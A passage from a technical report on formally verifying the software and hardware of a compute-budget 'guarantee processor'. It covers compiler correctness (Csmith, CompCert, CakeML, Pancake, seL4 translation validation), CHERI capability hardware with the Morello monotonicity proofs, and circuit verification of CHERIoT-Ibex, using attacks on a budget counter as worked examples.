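Suppose a bug in the compiler makes it choose `blt`. Both instructions give the same result for every *n* below 2^63, so tests with ordinary requests find nothing wrong. Now suppose the chip has used up its budget. The counter stands at 10^12, the remainder is 0, and a request arrives with *n* = 2^64 − 10^12. As a signed number, this is −10^12. Zero is not less than −10^12, so the program permits the work and adds *n* to the counter:

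10^12 + (2^64 − 10^12) = 2^64, which wraps to 0.

A single malformed request has restored the whole budget. The request still satisfies the proof's assumption that *n* is at least as large as the work the accelerator then does.

Real compilers have made very similar mistakes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a function that tests whether a signed 1 is greater than an unsigned 255. The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return "true" at every optimisation level, as if 255 were −1.

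### The Csmith study

Yang and colleagues found this bug with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared checksums of the program's global variables. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. The comparison is valid only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith generates programs that avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard and whose results do not depend on choices the standard leaves to the compiler.

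"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, all reported to the compilers' developers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Two of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM appeared even with optimisation disabled.

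Mainstream compilers have improved since then, and a budget counter is much simpler than the programs Csmith generates. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verification tool that still relies on Clang, LLVM's C compiler. Its developers consider the risk acceptable because Clang is well tested and their tool uses only a well-understood subset of C. This is reasonable for accidental bugs in ordinary use, but less reassuring if the chip's owner can search the machine code for one bad instruction and then construct a request that exploits it. Random testing is also unlikely to find a deliberate backdoor in a compiler.

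Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Compiling the firmware with two such compilers and comparing how the resulting programs behave is therefore an easy safeguard, but it reveals the `blt` bug only if someone tests a large enough *n*.

### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler for almost all of C, with a correctness proof in the Rocq proof assistant. Let P be a C program, A the assembly code that CompCert produces from it, and B(*x*) the set of observable behaviours of *x*, such as its calls to external functions and its accesses to device registers. The theorem is:

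If CompCert compiles P to A without an error, and P has no undefined behaviour, then B(A) ⊆ B(P).

This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. If the source never permits work beyond the limit, neither does the assembly code. A compiler pass that replaced `bltu` with `blt` would make the theorem false, so the compiler's developers could not complete the proof.

CompCert translates the program in many small passes, each with its own proof that it preserves behaviour. Some tasks are easier to check than to carry out. To assign variables to registers, for example, CompCert runs an unproved algorithm and then checks the result with a proved one. If a bug in the first algorithm produces a wrong assignment, the checker rejects it and compilation fails.

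The condition about undefined behaviour matters because the C standard places no requirements on a program that, for example, overflows a signed integer or writes past the end of an array. Compilers use this freedom to optimise. Several mainstream ones treat (*x* + 1) > *x* as always true for signed integers, since it can be false only after an overflow. If a programmer made the budget counter signed and guarded it with the test counter + *n* < counter, a compiler could delete the test. Yang and colleagues mention a real case from Google's Native Client, in which a routine source change introduced an invalid shift and the compiler, as the standard allowed, turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

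The repaired counter does not have this problem, because C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap. But CompCert's guarantee for the rule checker also requires the rest of the checker's code, such as its message parser, to be free of undefined behaviour, and this needs a separate proof. seL4's source-level proofs provide one for the kernel.

CompCert's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a real processor the stack can run out of space, and if it grows into the memory that holds the counter, the theorem does not apply. A designer needs a separate argument that the stack is large enough.

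### The unproved parts of CompCert

CompCert's proof begins after the compiler has read the source text and ends before an executable file exists. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what the proof does not cover.

At the start of a CompCert compilation, unproved code runs the preprocessor, splits the text into symbols and carries out "elaboration", which simplifies the program and adds types. The parser has had a proof since 2014 and the type checker since 2015. At the end, unproved code expands a few compound instructions, such as copying a block of memory, and prints the result as text. Another toolchain, usually GCC or LLVM, then assembles and links it. If the program calls a library built with another compiler, both compilers must also follow the same conventions, such as which registers hold the arguments. CompCert runs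 as an OCaml program generated from the Rocq code, so the generator and the OCaml compiler have to be correct too.

The bugs people have found in CompCert were in these parts. Yang and colleagues found six that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which was unproved at the time. In one, CompCert 1.6 compiled the expression −1 <= (1 && *x*) to "false", although it is always true because the right-hand side is either 0 or 1. This was the same confusion of signed and unsigned numbers as in the `blt` example. They also found two cases in which CompCert generated an offset too large for its instruction, and the assembler rejected the code. They found no bugs in the optimising middle of CompCert after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had bugs there.

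The later record is similar. Monniaux and Boulmé report that none of the problems found in CompCert were in its verified parts and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions. One bug in the code for copying memory affected four architectures, including RISC-V, and produced wrong programs without warning. In an extended version of CompCert, the printer wrote the instruction "nand" as "and", which inverts every bit of the result. Monniaux and Boulmé think systematic testing of these last steps would improve reliability more than removing the more exotic assumptions about Rocq.

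Some of the unproved code is now being proved. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome uses CompCert for the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. The software's generated code contains long sequences of memory copies, which CompCert compiles inefficiently. The developers of Chamois-CompCert, a variant of CompCert, wrote a proved pass that expands these copies, which makes the code faster and reduces what has to be trusted.

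CompCert generates code for Arm, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. The project's news page reports the release of version 3.17 in February 2026 and, in March, the compiler's qualification for an onboard computer of the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time a manufacturer of critical avionics software could count its use of the compiler as evidence towards certification. Errors still occasionally occur in the front end. For example, the release notes in NewReleases' *AbsInt/CompCert v3.17* list a fix to the elaboration of switch statements.

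### CakeML

CakeML is a programming language in the ML family, whose programs consist mostly of functions and leave memory management to a runtime system. Its compiler has a correctness proof in HOL4 that extends to a lower level than CompCert's, because the compiler produces machine code directly and the proof covers how each instruction is encoded into bytes. The compiler supports six architectures, including RISC-V.

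The CakeML compiler can also compile itself inside the logic. Its developers defined it as a mathematical function in HOL4 and obtained from this a CakeML program that provably computes the same function. They then had HOL4 evaluate the function on that program's source. The result is a theorem of the form

compile(source of the compiler) = these bytes.

Together with the compiler's correctness theorem, it shows that the bytes correctly implement the compiler. CakeML therefore needs no equivalent of the OCaml compiler that CompCert relies on. This also helps against an old attack in which a compromised compiler inserts a backdoor into every later version of itself, even when the source code is clean. No older compiler produces CakeML's executable, so the backdoor has no direct way to spread. The attack is still conceivable through the software that runs HOL4, because that software is itself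 compiled.

CakeML programs request memory as they run, and no compiler can guarantee that a given machine has enough. The theorem therefore guarantees that the machine code follows one of the source program's possible sequences of input and output, but allows it to stop partway if it runs out of memory.

The budget theorem still holds despite this exception, because if permitted work stays within the limit throughout a sequence, it also does so in every initial part of that sequence. Running out of memory can stop the counter but cannot make it return a wrong result. If the counter stops, as with a kernel crash, the limit holds only if the interlock blocks work by default. Otherwise, an owner could get past the limit by finding requests that exhaust the program's memory.

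The order of operations also matters, because the program may stop between any two of them. Suppose the program saves its count in storage that survives a restart. If it sends the permission first and runs out of memory before saving the new count, the chip does work that the counter never includes. The owner can repeat this after each restart. If the program saves the count first, the worst outcome is that the owner's count includes work the chip did not do.

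CakeML's theorem also allows a program to run out of memory before permitting anything, so showing that the program is usable requires a separate proof that it fits in the available memory. The runtime system can also pause the program at any time to reclaim memory, so the program may answer too late if the interlock sets a deadline.

### Pancake

Pancake, UNSW's language for drivers and other low-level code, uses the lower half of the CakeML compiler. Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues explain in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) that the language has no runtime system and reserves all memory in advance. Every value is a machine word, apart from structures and pointers to code. There is no undefined behaviour, and arithmetic that overflows wraps round.

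If a program's functions call themselves only as their last step, the compiler also calculates the largest stack the program can need. The developers have proved that this amount is enough. A designer who reserves that much avoids CakeML's memory exception, so the machine code has the same observable input and output as the source program.

CakeML's proofs assumed that nothing outside the program can read or change its memory. This is false for a driver, whose device registers are memory addresses that the hardware also uses. Pancake therefore has separate instructions for shared memory. Its semantics treats each use as an observable event, and the proof shows that the compiler preserves these events in the machine code.

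As a test, a doctoral student with no previous experience of verification spent about three months translating an Ethernet driver from C into Pancake and verifying it. The driver has 411 lines, and the annotations and models for the proof have about 1,250. The Pancake version uses about 10% more processor time than the C version. The proof covers specific properties, such as that the driver writes only permitted values to the device and does not lose packets.

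For this proof, Zhao and colleagues translate the annotated source into the input language of Viper, an automatic verification tool. Their translator treats every arithmetic overflow as an error, so it would have rejected the first version of the budget counter. But nobody has yet verified the translator, and no single theorem connects its results with the compiler's proof. As of January 2025, the compiler's proof covered only programs that start at their main function, but the driver has several functions that the operating system calls repeatedly.

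The budget counter could avoid both gaps. It is small enough to verify directly in HOL4, where a proof about its source code combines with the compiler's theorem into one theorem about the machine code. If it is written as an endless loop that waits for requests, it also needs only one starting point. The developers have verified simple programs in HOL4 this way, such as a loop that adds up an array. Calls to seL4 would still pass through a small amount of code outside the proof.

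Pancake is becoming more practical. Shen's 2025 thesis, *Evaluating programming languages for verified LionsOS components*, reports translating more than 20 components of LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4, into Pancake. The components total over 5,500 lines. Truong's thesis from the same year, *Improving the safety of the Pancake language*, found that the deliberate lack of type checks had become a major problem for programmers. The developers added some checks in August 2025 and function inlining, an optimisation, in February 2026, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Pancake Systems Language*. The abstract of a 2026 seL4 Summit talk describes Pancake as "mature enough" for the group's systems engineers to use. Its compiler and verification tools are still under development.

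### Checking seL4's machine code

The seL4 team checks the compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein checked the 11,736 machine instructions that GCC had produced from about 9,500 lines of kernel code.

They had first tried CompCert, which compiled seL4 successfully. But CompCert's proof is in Rocq and seL4's is in Isabelle/HOL, and the two proofs might be based on different interpretations of C, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard's rules. Heiser adds that seL4 ran considerably slower when compiled with CompCert and that industry prefers GCC.

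The check converts the C source and the machine code into graphs whose nodes assign a value, choose between two paths or call a function. For the machine code, it starts with a decompiler in HOL4, which uses a formal model of the Arm instruction set to describe what each function does to registers and memory. The decompiler also produces a proof that this description is accurate. For the source, the check starts from the same Isabelle description of the C code that seL4's other proofs use.

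SMT solvers then compare the graphs. An SMT solver is a program that automatically determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. In the budget counter example, the source graph would contain an unsigned comparison and the machine code graph a signed one. The tool would use the solver to search for values of *n* and the counter that lead to different results. The solver could return *n* = 2^64 − 10^12 and counter = 10^12, the values that make the attack work. If the compiler had chosen `bltu`, the solver would prove that no such values exist, without trying them all.

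Loops need an additional argument by induction because the solver cannot check an unlimited number of iterations. The tool assumes that the program never reaches an error, such as an invalid pointer or a signed overflow, because seL4's source-level proofs have already ruled out such errors.

Sewell and colleagues successfully checked the machine code for every function that the earlier proofs covered, using GCC 4.5.1 at its first optimisation level. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses for speed, they could decompile 98% of the functions and check most of the decompiled functions that had no loops. Using the first level makes system calls 15–20% slower, which hardly matters for the budget counter.

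The compiler and linker do not have to be trusted. GCC need not even follow the C standard, as long as its output matches the meaning that the kernel's proofs give to the source. The solvers, the tool that prepares their queries, the model of the instruction set and the step that loads the executable into HOL4 must all be correct. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an attempt to repeat the solvers' work inside Isabelle/HOL, where each step would have a checked proof. Like the source-level proofs, the check leaves out the kernel's assembly routines and its direct accesses to hardware.

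The first version covered 32-bit Arm (ARMv7), and the team extended the method to 64-bit RISC-V in 2021. Heiser says the extension was difficult because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the word size. He expected 64-bit Arm to be manageable, but not useful until the C code for that architecture had a proof. The C code now has one, but the machine code is still unchecked. Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* listed this check in 2022 among the steps that still needed funding. A guarantee processor that runs seL4 on a 64-bit Arm core would therefore have to rely on the compiler to translate the C code correctly.

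### Trust and the cost of updates

The table compares the approaches. All of them also rely on a proof assistant and on a processor that follows the instruction-set model.

| | Language | What else must be trusted | When the program changes | When the compiler changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | almost all of C | parts of the front end, expansion and printing of instructions, assembler, linker, OCaml | recompile | prove the changed passes again |
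| CakeML | ML-style functional language | external code for input and output | recompile | prove the changed passes again |
| Pancake | Pancake | linker and external code; for drivers also the translator, Viper and its solvers | recompile | prove the changed passes again |
| seL4's check | the subset of C that its tools accept | solvers, comparison tool, loading of the executable | check the new machine code | check the new machine code |

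In every case, changing the program also means updating the proof about its source, which is usually most of the work. A verified compiler requires nothing more, because its theorem holds for every program it accepts. A check of the compiler's output has to run again for each new executable and may fail even when the compiler made no mistake, for instance because a solver runs out of time. A specialist then has to find out why. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of check "fragile".

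When the compiler changes, the advantage shifts to checking its output. Each new optimisation in CompCert needs a proof, which can take a lot of work and is one reason the code it produces is slower than GCC's. Sewell argues in a doctoral thesis on the seL4 tools that checking the output makes it possible to use many complex optimisations without dealing with each one separately.

A guarantee processor's firmware changes more often than its compiler needs to, which favours a verified compiler for the rule checker. CompCert has the longest industrial record and accepts existing C code. Pancake leaves less to trust but is still a research language. The check for the seL4 kernel already exists on two architectures, and there is little reason to replace it.

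The parties who sign firmware updates would also have to confirm that the executable comes from the source they reviewed. If they use a verified compiler, each party can compile the source itself and compare the resulting bytes, provided that they all use the same version and settings and, for CompCert, the same assembler and linker. seL4's method lets a party check an executable directly, even if a rival government compiled it with a compiler that nobody else trusts.

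## CHERI: memory protection built into the instruction set

seL4's integrity theorem keeps other programs away from the page that holds the budget counter, but the rule checker itself must be able to write there. The MMU applies the same rights to all of the rule checker's code, so a bug in the part that parses messages can overwrite the count. CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, addresses faults of this kind. It is an extension to existing instruction sets from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, in which the processor checks each memory access against limits attached to the pointer.

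### An out-of-bounds write

Suppose the parser copies each request into a 64-byte buffer at addresses 4096 to 4159, and the counter occupies the next eight bytes, 4160 to 4167. The parser uses the length given in the message without checking it. An owner sends 72 bytes, and the last eight are zero. On an ordinary processor a pointer is only a number, so the copying loop continues past 4159 and resets the counter to zero. The MMU allows the write because the page belongs to the rule checker.

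On a CHERI processor, a pointer is a hardware capability. It contains an address, lower and upper bounds, and permissions such as read, write and execute. On a 64-bit machine, these fit into 128 bits. Another bit, the tag, shows whether the capability is valid. The hardware keeps a tag for every aligned 16-byte block of memory, and software cannot address the tags.

Arm has built an experimental processor with CHERI, called Morello. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, print part of its definition, which makes four checks before an access. For a write of eight bytes, they amount to this:

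```
to store 8 bytes through capability c:
    if c's tag is 0:                        fault
    if c is sealed:                         fault
    if c lacks permission to write:         fault
    if any of the bytes is out of bounds:   fault
    write the bytes and clear the tag of that memory block
```

The parser's capability for the buffer has a lower bound of 4096 and an upper bound of 4160, and an address *A* is within bounds if 4096 ≤ *A* < 4160. If the loop copies eight bytes at a time, the first eight writes succeed. The ninth starts at 4160, so the processor raises an exception and the count doesn't change.

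An attacker who already runs code inside the parser could try to make a pointer that reaches the counter. If they request bounds of 72 bytes, the processor returns a capability with its tag cleared, and using it raises an exception. They can write the bit pattern of a capability for the counter into memory as ordinary data and load it back, but the write clears the tag. They can also move the pointer's address to 4160, but its bounds do not change. CHERI allows this because C programs often move a pointer briefly outside its array.

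Software can reduce the rights of a capability but never increase them, a rule that RISC-V International (2024) calls monotonicity in its draft CHERI standard. When the processor starts, it provides a few root capabilities, which typically cover all of memory. Software derives every other capability from these.

An address and two full bounds would take 192 bits, so CHERI compresses the bounds by storing them relative to the address. Small regions can have exact bounds, but the bounds of large regions must be multiples of some power of two. Software that sets up a buffer of many megabytes may therefore have to leave a gap after it, because the rounded bounds could otherwise include the counter.

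### Sealing and compartments

The attacker in the parser can still use every capability the parser holds. If one of these covers the counter, the processor allows the write. To prevent this, a designer can split the rule checker into two compartments that share an address space but hold different capabilities, and give only the counter's compartment access to the eight bytes at 4160.

The parser still has to submit requests, which it can do with sealed capabilities. Software cannot alter a sealed capability or use it to access data directly. On Morello, the parser could hold a sealed pair with matching type numbers, one for the counter's code and one for its data. A special branch instruction checks that the types match, unseals both capabilities and jumps to the address in the first. The counter's code is then running, so the parser never gets to use the unsealed capabilities. The parser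 also cannot change the address, so it cannot jump past the test *n* <= LIMIT − counter to the line that permits the work. Before returning, the counter's code has to clear its own capabilities from the registers, because the hardware does not do so automatically.

seL4's kernel capabilities have a similar purpose, but they never leave the kernel, which checks them in software when a program makes a call. A program holds CHERI's hardware capabilities in its own registers and memory and can copy them freely, and the processor checks them at every access without involving the kernel. A hardware capability can cover a single byte. But seL4 keeps track of the tokens it issues and can withdraw them, whereas copies of a hardware capability may be anywhere in memory.

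Running the parser and the counter as separate seL4 programs would also keep the parser away from the counter. *Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* (Nienhuis, 2021) explains why this approach scales poorly. Each process has its own address space, and all processes share the limited room in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations. A missing translation delays an instruction by 10 to 100 cycles, and performance collapses if misses are constant. A guarantee processor with four or five programs is unlikely to have this problem. CHERI is more useful for dividing one program into dozens of parts, or on microcontrollers, which usually have no memory management unit (MMU).

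### Instruction sets that a computer can read

Proving that no sequence of instructions can forge a capability requires an exact definition of every instruction. Processor manuals traditionally describe instructions in prose and informal pseudocode. Arm's manual for the architecture Morello is based on has about 8,200 pages, and Morello adds another 1,200.

Sail is a language for writing instruction definitions that software can process. A Sail definition specifies how an instruction's bits encode its operands and what the instruction does to registers and memory. The definition of one Morello instruction that loads a capability is 7,300 lines long, including everything the definition uses.

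Tools translate the same Sail text into a C program that emulates the processor and into definitions for a proof assistant. Engineers can find mistakes in the Sail definition by running real software on the emulator, and they can use the proof assistant to prove theorems about the same instruction set. Another tool generates test programs for processors from the Sail text. According to the researchers' post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog, engineers with no background in formal methods could write and maintain the Sail definitions.

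Arm writes its definitions in its own language, ASL, so Bauereiss and colleagues translated Morello's definition into Sail automatically. They ran the resulting emulator on tests from Arm's internal suite of more than 25,000, and its pass rate was 98.1% relative to Arm's own simulator. Most of the differences came from features that Arm's definition leaves out, such as parts of the debugging support, and none affected the security property. These results are good evidence that the Sail definition is accurate, but weaker evidence for the version in the proof assistant, because nobody has proved that the emulator and that version agree.

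The researchers wrote a Sail model of RISC-V as the starting point for their CHERI version, and RISC-V International has since adopted that model as the reference formal model of the instruction set. The organization's *CHERI Ratification Plan* also lists a Sail model of the CHERI extension as implemented. A proof about the budget counter's machine code on RISC-V could therefore use the standards body's definition of each instruction.

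### The monotonicity theorem

Nienhuis and others published the first machine-checked proof for a complete CHERI instruction set in 2020. It covers CHERI-MIPS, a research version based on the older MIPS instruction set. The specification is about 6,000 lines long and complete enough to boot an operating system. The proof describes each step of the processor in terms of nine abstract actions, such as storing data or restricting a capability. From these, Nienhuis derived which capabilities arbitrary code can obtain and which memory it can overwrite before control passes to another domain. The work also exposed bugs in the specification.

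Morello's specification is ten times larger than that of CHERI-MIPS. It has 62,000 lines of ASL, covers 409 instructions and becomes 210,000 lines when translated into Isabelle/HOL. For CHERI-MIPS, researchers had to annotate each instruction with its intended action, so Bauereiss and colleagues developed a method for Morello that needs less manual work.

Their theorem concerns the capabilities that a program can reach from a machine state *s*, written here as *R*(*s*). This set contains the capabilities in registers that the program may read, those in memory that it can load through another reachable capability, and everything it can derive from these. It can derive capabilities by narrowing or sealing them, or by unsealing them if it holds another capability that authorises this. If running any sequence of instructions takes the machine from *s* to *s*′, then

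*R*(*s*′) ⊆ *R*(*s*),

provided that five conditions hold:

1. Features that bypass the rules are switched off. In particular, no external debugger is active, and two experimental instructions that can set tags are disabled.
2. The capabilities in *s* are well formed, with bounds inside the 64-bit address space.
3. No instruction raises an exception.
4. The translation from virtual to physical addresses does not change.
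5. If the code jumps through a sealed capability, it could already reach the unsealed version.

Exceptions and most jumps through sealed capabilities transfer control to code with different rights, such as the kernel or the counter's compartment. The guarantee holds only until that transfer, and one has to apply the theorem again to the new code. The fourth condition matters because capabilities contain virtual addresses. A faulty kernel could map one of the parser's addresses to the physical memory that holds the counter, which would give the parser access to the counter without changing any capability. The code that manages address translation therefore stays in the trusted computing base.

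Bauereiss and colleagues also proved that a program needs a capability with suitable bounds and permissions for every load or store. Suppose that none of the capabilities the parser can reach permits writing to the counter. The theorem implies that the parser cannot obtain one that does, even if an attacker has replaced all its code. The counter therefore keeps its value until the parser calls another compartment or an exception occurs. This guarantee is similar to the one seL4's integrity theorem gives between programs, but it applies within a single program.

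The proof reduces the theorem to four properties of single instructions. They restrict which capabilities an instruction can put into registers, which it can store in memory, when it can access privileged registers, and when it can access memory. If every instruction has these properties, the theorem follows by induction on the number of instructions executed.

Compressed bounds caused the most difficulty. Suppose a program asks to narrow a capability's bounds from *B* and *T* to *b* and *t*, where *B* ≤ *b* < *t* ≤ *T*. The processor may have to round the new bounds outwards to multiples of 2^*e*, and the proof must show that the rounded bounds stay within the old ones. The processor chooses the smallest exponent *e* at which some available bounds enclose the requested region. The old bounds also enclose it, so their exponent is at least *e*, and *B* and *T* are therefore multiples of 2^*e*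 too. Rounding *b* down gives the largest multiple of 2^*e* that does not exceed *b*. Since *B* is such a multiple, the result cannot be below *B*. Likewise, rounding *t* up cannot give a result above *T*. Part of the formal proof of this lemma depends on an SMT solver whose answers Isabelle does not recheck.

A tool generated about 37,000 lines of the proof. The other 17,500 lines include 8,600 that deal with Morello's own definitions, and the rest deal with the general theory. Two people did the main work in about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. They worked from weekly snapshots of the architecture while Arm was still designing it.

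### Flaws found during the proof

The Morello team found three previously unknown flaws that broke monotonicity. First, the function that narrows a capability's bounds could wrongly change some of their top bits. Second, a branch instruction could modify a sealed capability, which then became available to exception-handling code. The third flaw would have been the most useful for attacking the budget counter. An instruction that zeroes a block of memory lacked some capability checks, so the parser could have used it to reset the count without permission to write there.

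Arm corrected all three faults before it sent the chip's design to be manufactured. Otherwise, every processor that followed the instruction set would have had them, and they would probably have been impossible to repair afterwards. The design had three faults this serious even though specialists were already reviewing it, which is a strong argument for doing such proofs early.

### From the instruction set to a chip

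The theorem covers Arm's definition of what the instructions do, not the circuits that carry them out. Morello's circuits work on many instructions at once, cache data and predict branches. If a circuit sends a write to memory before the bounds check has finished, an attacker can reset the counter even though the theorem is correct. The researchers wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper that verifying Morello's hardware would be "beyond the current state of the art". Engineers have since compared the circuit of a much smaller CHERI core, CHERIoT-Ibex, with its instruction set.

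The instruction set also does not specify how long operations take or how much power they use, so the theorem cannot exclude leaks through either. The theorem assumes a single core. On a chip with several cores, the 16 bytes of a capability and its tag must change together. If one core stores a valid capability while an attacker's program on another core writes ordinary data to the same 16 bytes, and the chip mixes the two results, the attacker's data could end up with a valid tag.

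The theorem also doesn't cover DMA, because CHERI checks only the instructions that a processor executes. Stopping an accelerator's own transfers still requires an IOMMU or a similar component.

A guarantee processor might well use RISC-V, to which the Morello theorem does not apply. The four properties are not specific to Arm, so most of the general theory should carry over, but someone has to prove the properties for each RISC-V instruction. RISC-V International will consider any future capability encoding for ratification only after the protection properties have been formally verified for it.

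The monotonicity theorem also doesn't cover what happens when compartments call each other, which depends on software conventions such as which registers the counter's code clears before it returns. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) presents a later proof about the secure encapsulation of software components on Morello, which is closer to what a split rule checker needs.

### Errors that CHERI does not prevent

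The first version of the budget counter, whose 64-bit total wraps round to zero, would run on a CHERI processor without raising an exception. The program does the addition in a register, then writes the result to its own eight bytes of memory. CHERI also would not catch a compiler choosing the wrong comparison instruction, or a rule that omits integer operations. RISC-V International writes in the draft standard that CHERI "does not prevent the expression of vulnerable software designs".

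Even for memory errors, the protection depends on software setting the bounds correctly. If the buffer and the counter are fields of one structure, and the compiler creates one capability for the whole structure, the 72-byte message can overwrite the counter without going out of bounds. A bug in the CHERI compiler, an adapted version of LLVM, can leave bounds too wide, but the resulting code still cannot exceed the capabilities it holds, because the monotonicity theorem applies to all machine code.

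Another gap is temporal safety, which means preventing a program from using a pointer to memory after giving that memory back. Suppose the parser frees its buffer but keeps the capability, and the rule checker then reuses the same memory for the counter. The old capability still has a valid tag, and its bounds cover the counter, so the parser can write to the counter. Monotonicity does not prevent this, because the parser obtained the capability legitimately.

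The usual remedy is revocation, in which the system quarantines freed memory, searches the rest of memory for capabilities that point to it, and clears their tags before reusing the memory. Some CHERI processors speed this up by recording which pages contain capabilities. A guarantee processor could avoid the problem in its rule checker by reserving all memory in advance and never freeing any, as Pancake programs do.

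Bauereiss and colleagues cite an analysis of vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019, which estimated that CHERI's memory safety would have reliably stopped 30% to 70% of them, depending on how the software used it. That would be a large improvement for ordinary products. But a state with thousands of experts needs to find only one of the remaining vulnerabilities, so CHERI alone is not enough for a guarantee processor.

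CHERI adds little to a rule checker that already has a complete proof, since such a program never makes an out-of-bounds access. It is more valuable for the surrounding code that nobody is likely to verify, such as a network stack or a large message parser. Moving existing code to CHERI takes relatively little work. Porting FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, required changing 0.18% of the lines in its kernel and 0.04% in its other programs. Older code that still uses plain numbers as pointers can run under a single default capability that confines it as a whole.

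The drawback of this protection is that an attack that would have silently changed memory now stops the program. An owner could crash the parser at will with a 72-byte message, so the interlock must again block work by default.

### Standards and products in 2026

RISC-V International planned to freeze its CHERI standard in June 2025 and ratify it that August, but missed both dates. In May 2026 the draft was still in the "Stable" state, in which anything could change but only limited changes are likely. The draft defines 32-bit and 64-bit versions, both called RVY. Its hypervisor extension and its instructions for sealing capabilities with separate types are still experimental. Support in mainstream compilers is also at an early stage. In January 2026, Richardson (2026) submitted a patch, *Introduce RVY extension feature*, to add the first parts of the standard to the main version of LLVM.

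CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, is closer to practical use. In *CHERIoT 1.0* (November 2025), the CHERIoT Platform announced a finished specification and promised to support it for years. Two processor cores implement it: CHERIoT-Ibex, a simple design that starts at most one instruction per cycle, and the larger Kudu, which can start two. According to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released*, version 2.0 should follow the RISC-V standard, and programs written for 1.0 should need only recompiling.

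The first commercial CHERI chips use CHERIoT-Ibex. SCI Semiconductor, a British company, designs and packages its ICENI chips in the UK and has them made in Germany. By September 2026 it had produced its first devices and received more than £2 million in orders, plus £7.7 million in government contracts, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). These sums are small for the chip industry, but CHERI has now moved beyond research prototypes such as Morello. OpenTitan's next chip is also due to include CHERI.

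Buyers can now also look for a label. CHERI Alliance's *"CHERI Enabled" program* (2026) describes how the industry group awards it. An applicant fills in a questionnaire, and assessors review the answers and interview the designers. The well-chosen questions cover which operations can access memory without naming a capability, which can set a tag on arbitrary data, and how the design keeps tags correct when two writes overlap. Applicants must also explain how they handle temporal safety and how they evaluated the design's security.

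The CHERI Alliance does not yet test products independently. It relies on the applicant's good faith, and a company that intentionally misleads the assessors may be barred from applying again. Applicants run a public test suite themselves, which covers some of the properties. The guidelines recommend formal verification of the circuit, fuzzing and attacks by a red team. The first version of the programme, from March 2026, covers only processor designs, not finished chips or software.

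Such a label can help a manufacturer choose a core, but it is less useful to governments that suspect each other of cheating, because a state could answer the questionnaire about one design and manufacture another. The Alliance does publish the answers for every approved product, so inspectors would at least have specific claims to test against the circuit.

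## CHERIoT-Ibex: checking a processor's circuit against its instruction set

A correct program can still fail if the processor's circuit does not do what the instruction set prescribes. Nobody has proved that Morello's circuit follows its instruction set, but engineers have come much further with CHERIoT-Ibex, a small 32-bit RISC-V core with hardware capabilities. Microsoft built it from lowRISC's open-source Ibex core, which is also the main processor in the OpenTitan security chip. In its default configuration, CHERIoT-Ibex has no cache, branch predictor or virtual memory, which makes it feasible to check nearly all of the circuit's behavior against the instruction set.

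### Pipelines, stalls and interrupts

In an instruction set, each instruction finishes before the next one starts, but the circuit may work on several in the same clock cycle. CHERIoT-Ibex has a three-stage pipeline. The first stage fetches an instruction, the second decodes and executes it, and the third, called writeback, puts the result into a register.

Suppose the budget counter loads the count from memory and then subtracts it from the limit. The memory may take several cycles to return the count, and the subtraction has to wait for it. If the circuit starts the subtraction one cycle too early, it uses whatever number the register held before. If that number was zero, the whole budget appears unspent and the program permits the work.

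The circuit's state also rarely corresponds to a whole number of finished instructions. An instruction changes the core's control registers at the end of the execute stage, but changes the general-purpose registers only in the writeback stage. An interrupt can arrive between the two, or while a memory request is outstanding. The circuit also stores data that the instruction set does not have, such as a few precomputed bits beside each compressed capability that let it decode the bounds faster.

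### Translating the Sail model

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) compared the processor's circuit with its Sail model, the machine-readable definition of its instructions. They used Jasper, a commercial model checker from Cadence. Jasper reads SystemVerilog, the language of the core's RTL, but not Sail, so the team wrote a prototype compiler from Sail to SystemVerilog.

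The compiler outputs a block of logic with no memory of its own. The block takes the complete state before an instruction, the instruction, and any data that memory will return, and it outputs the complete state afterwards. *End to End Formal Verification of the CHERIoT-ibex Processor* (Melham, 2024) reports that Jasper needed about 20 minutes to load this large block.

An earlier verification of another CHERI core, CHERI-Flute, relied on translation by hand. It covered only instructions that succeed, because specifying the more than a dozen ways an instruction can fail would have taken too much work. The compiler removes this restriction, but it has not been proved correct. The team ran Sail's existing tests on the compiler's output and found few errors.

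They also had to change the Sail model. In a few places it required one behaviour where the RISC-V standard allows several, and they made the expansion of 16-bit instructions a separate step to keep the logic small. They are confident that their version still complies with RISC-V, but the theorem is about that version, not the original.

### Observational correctness

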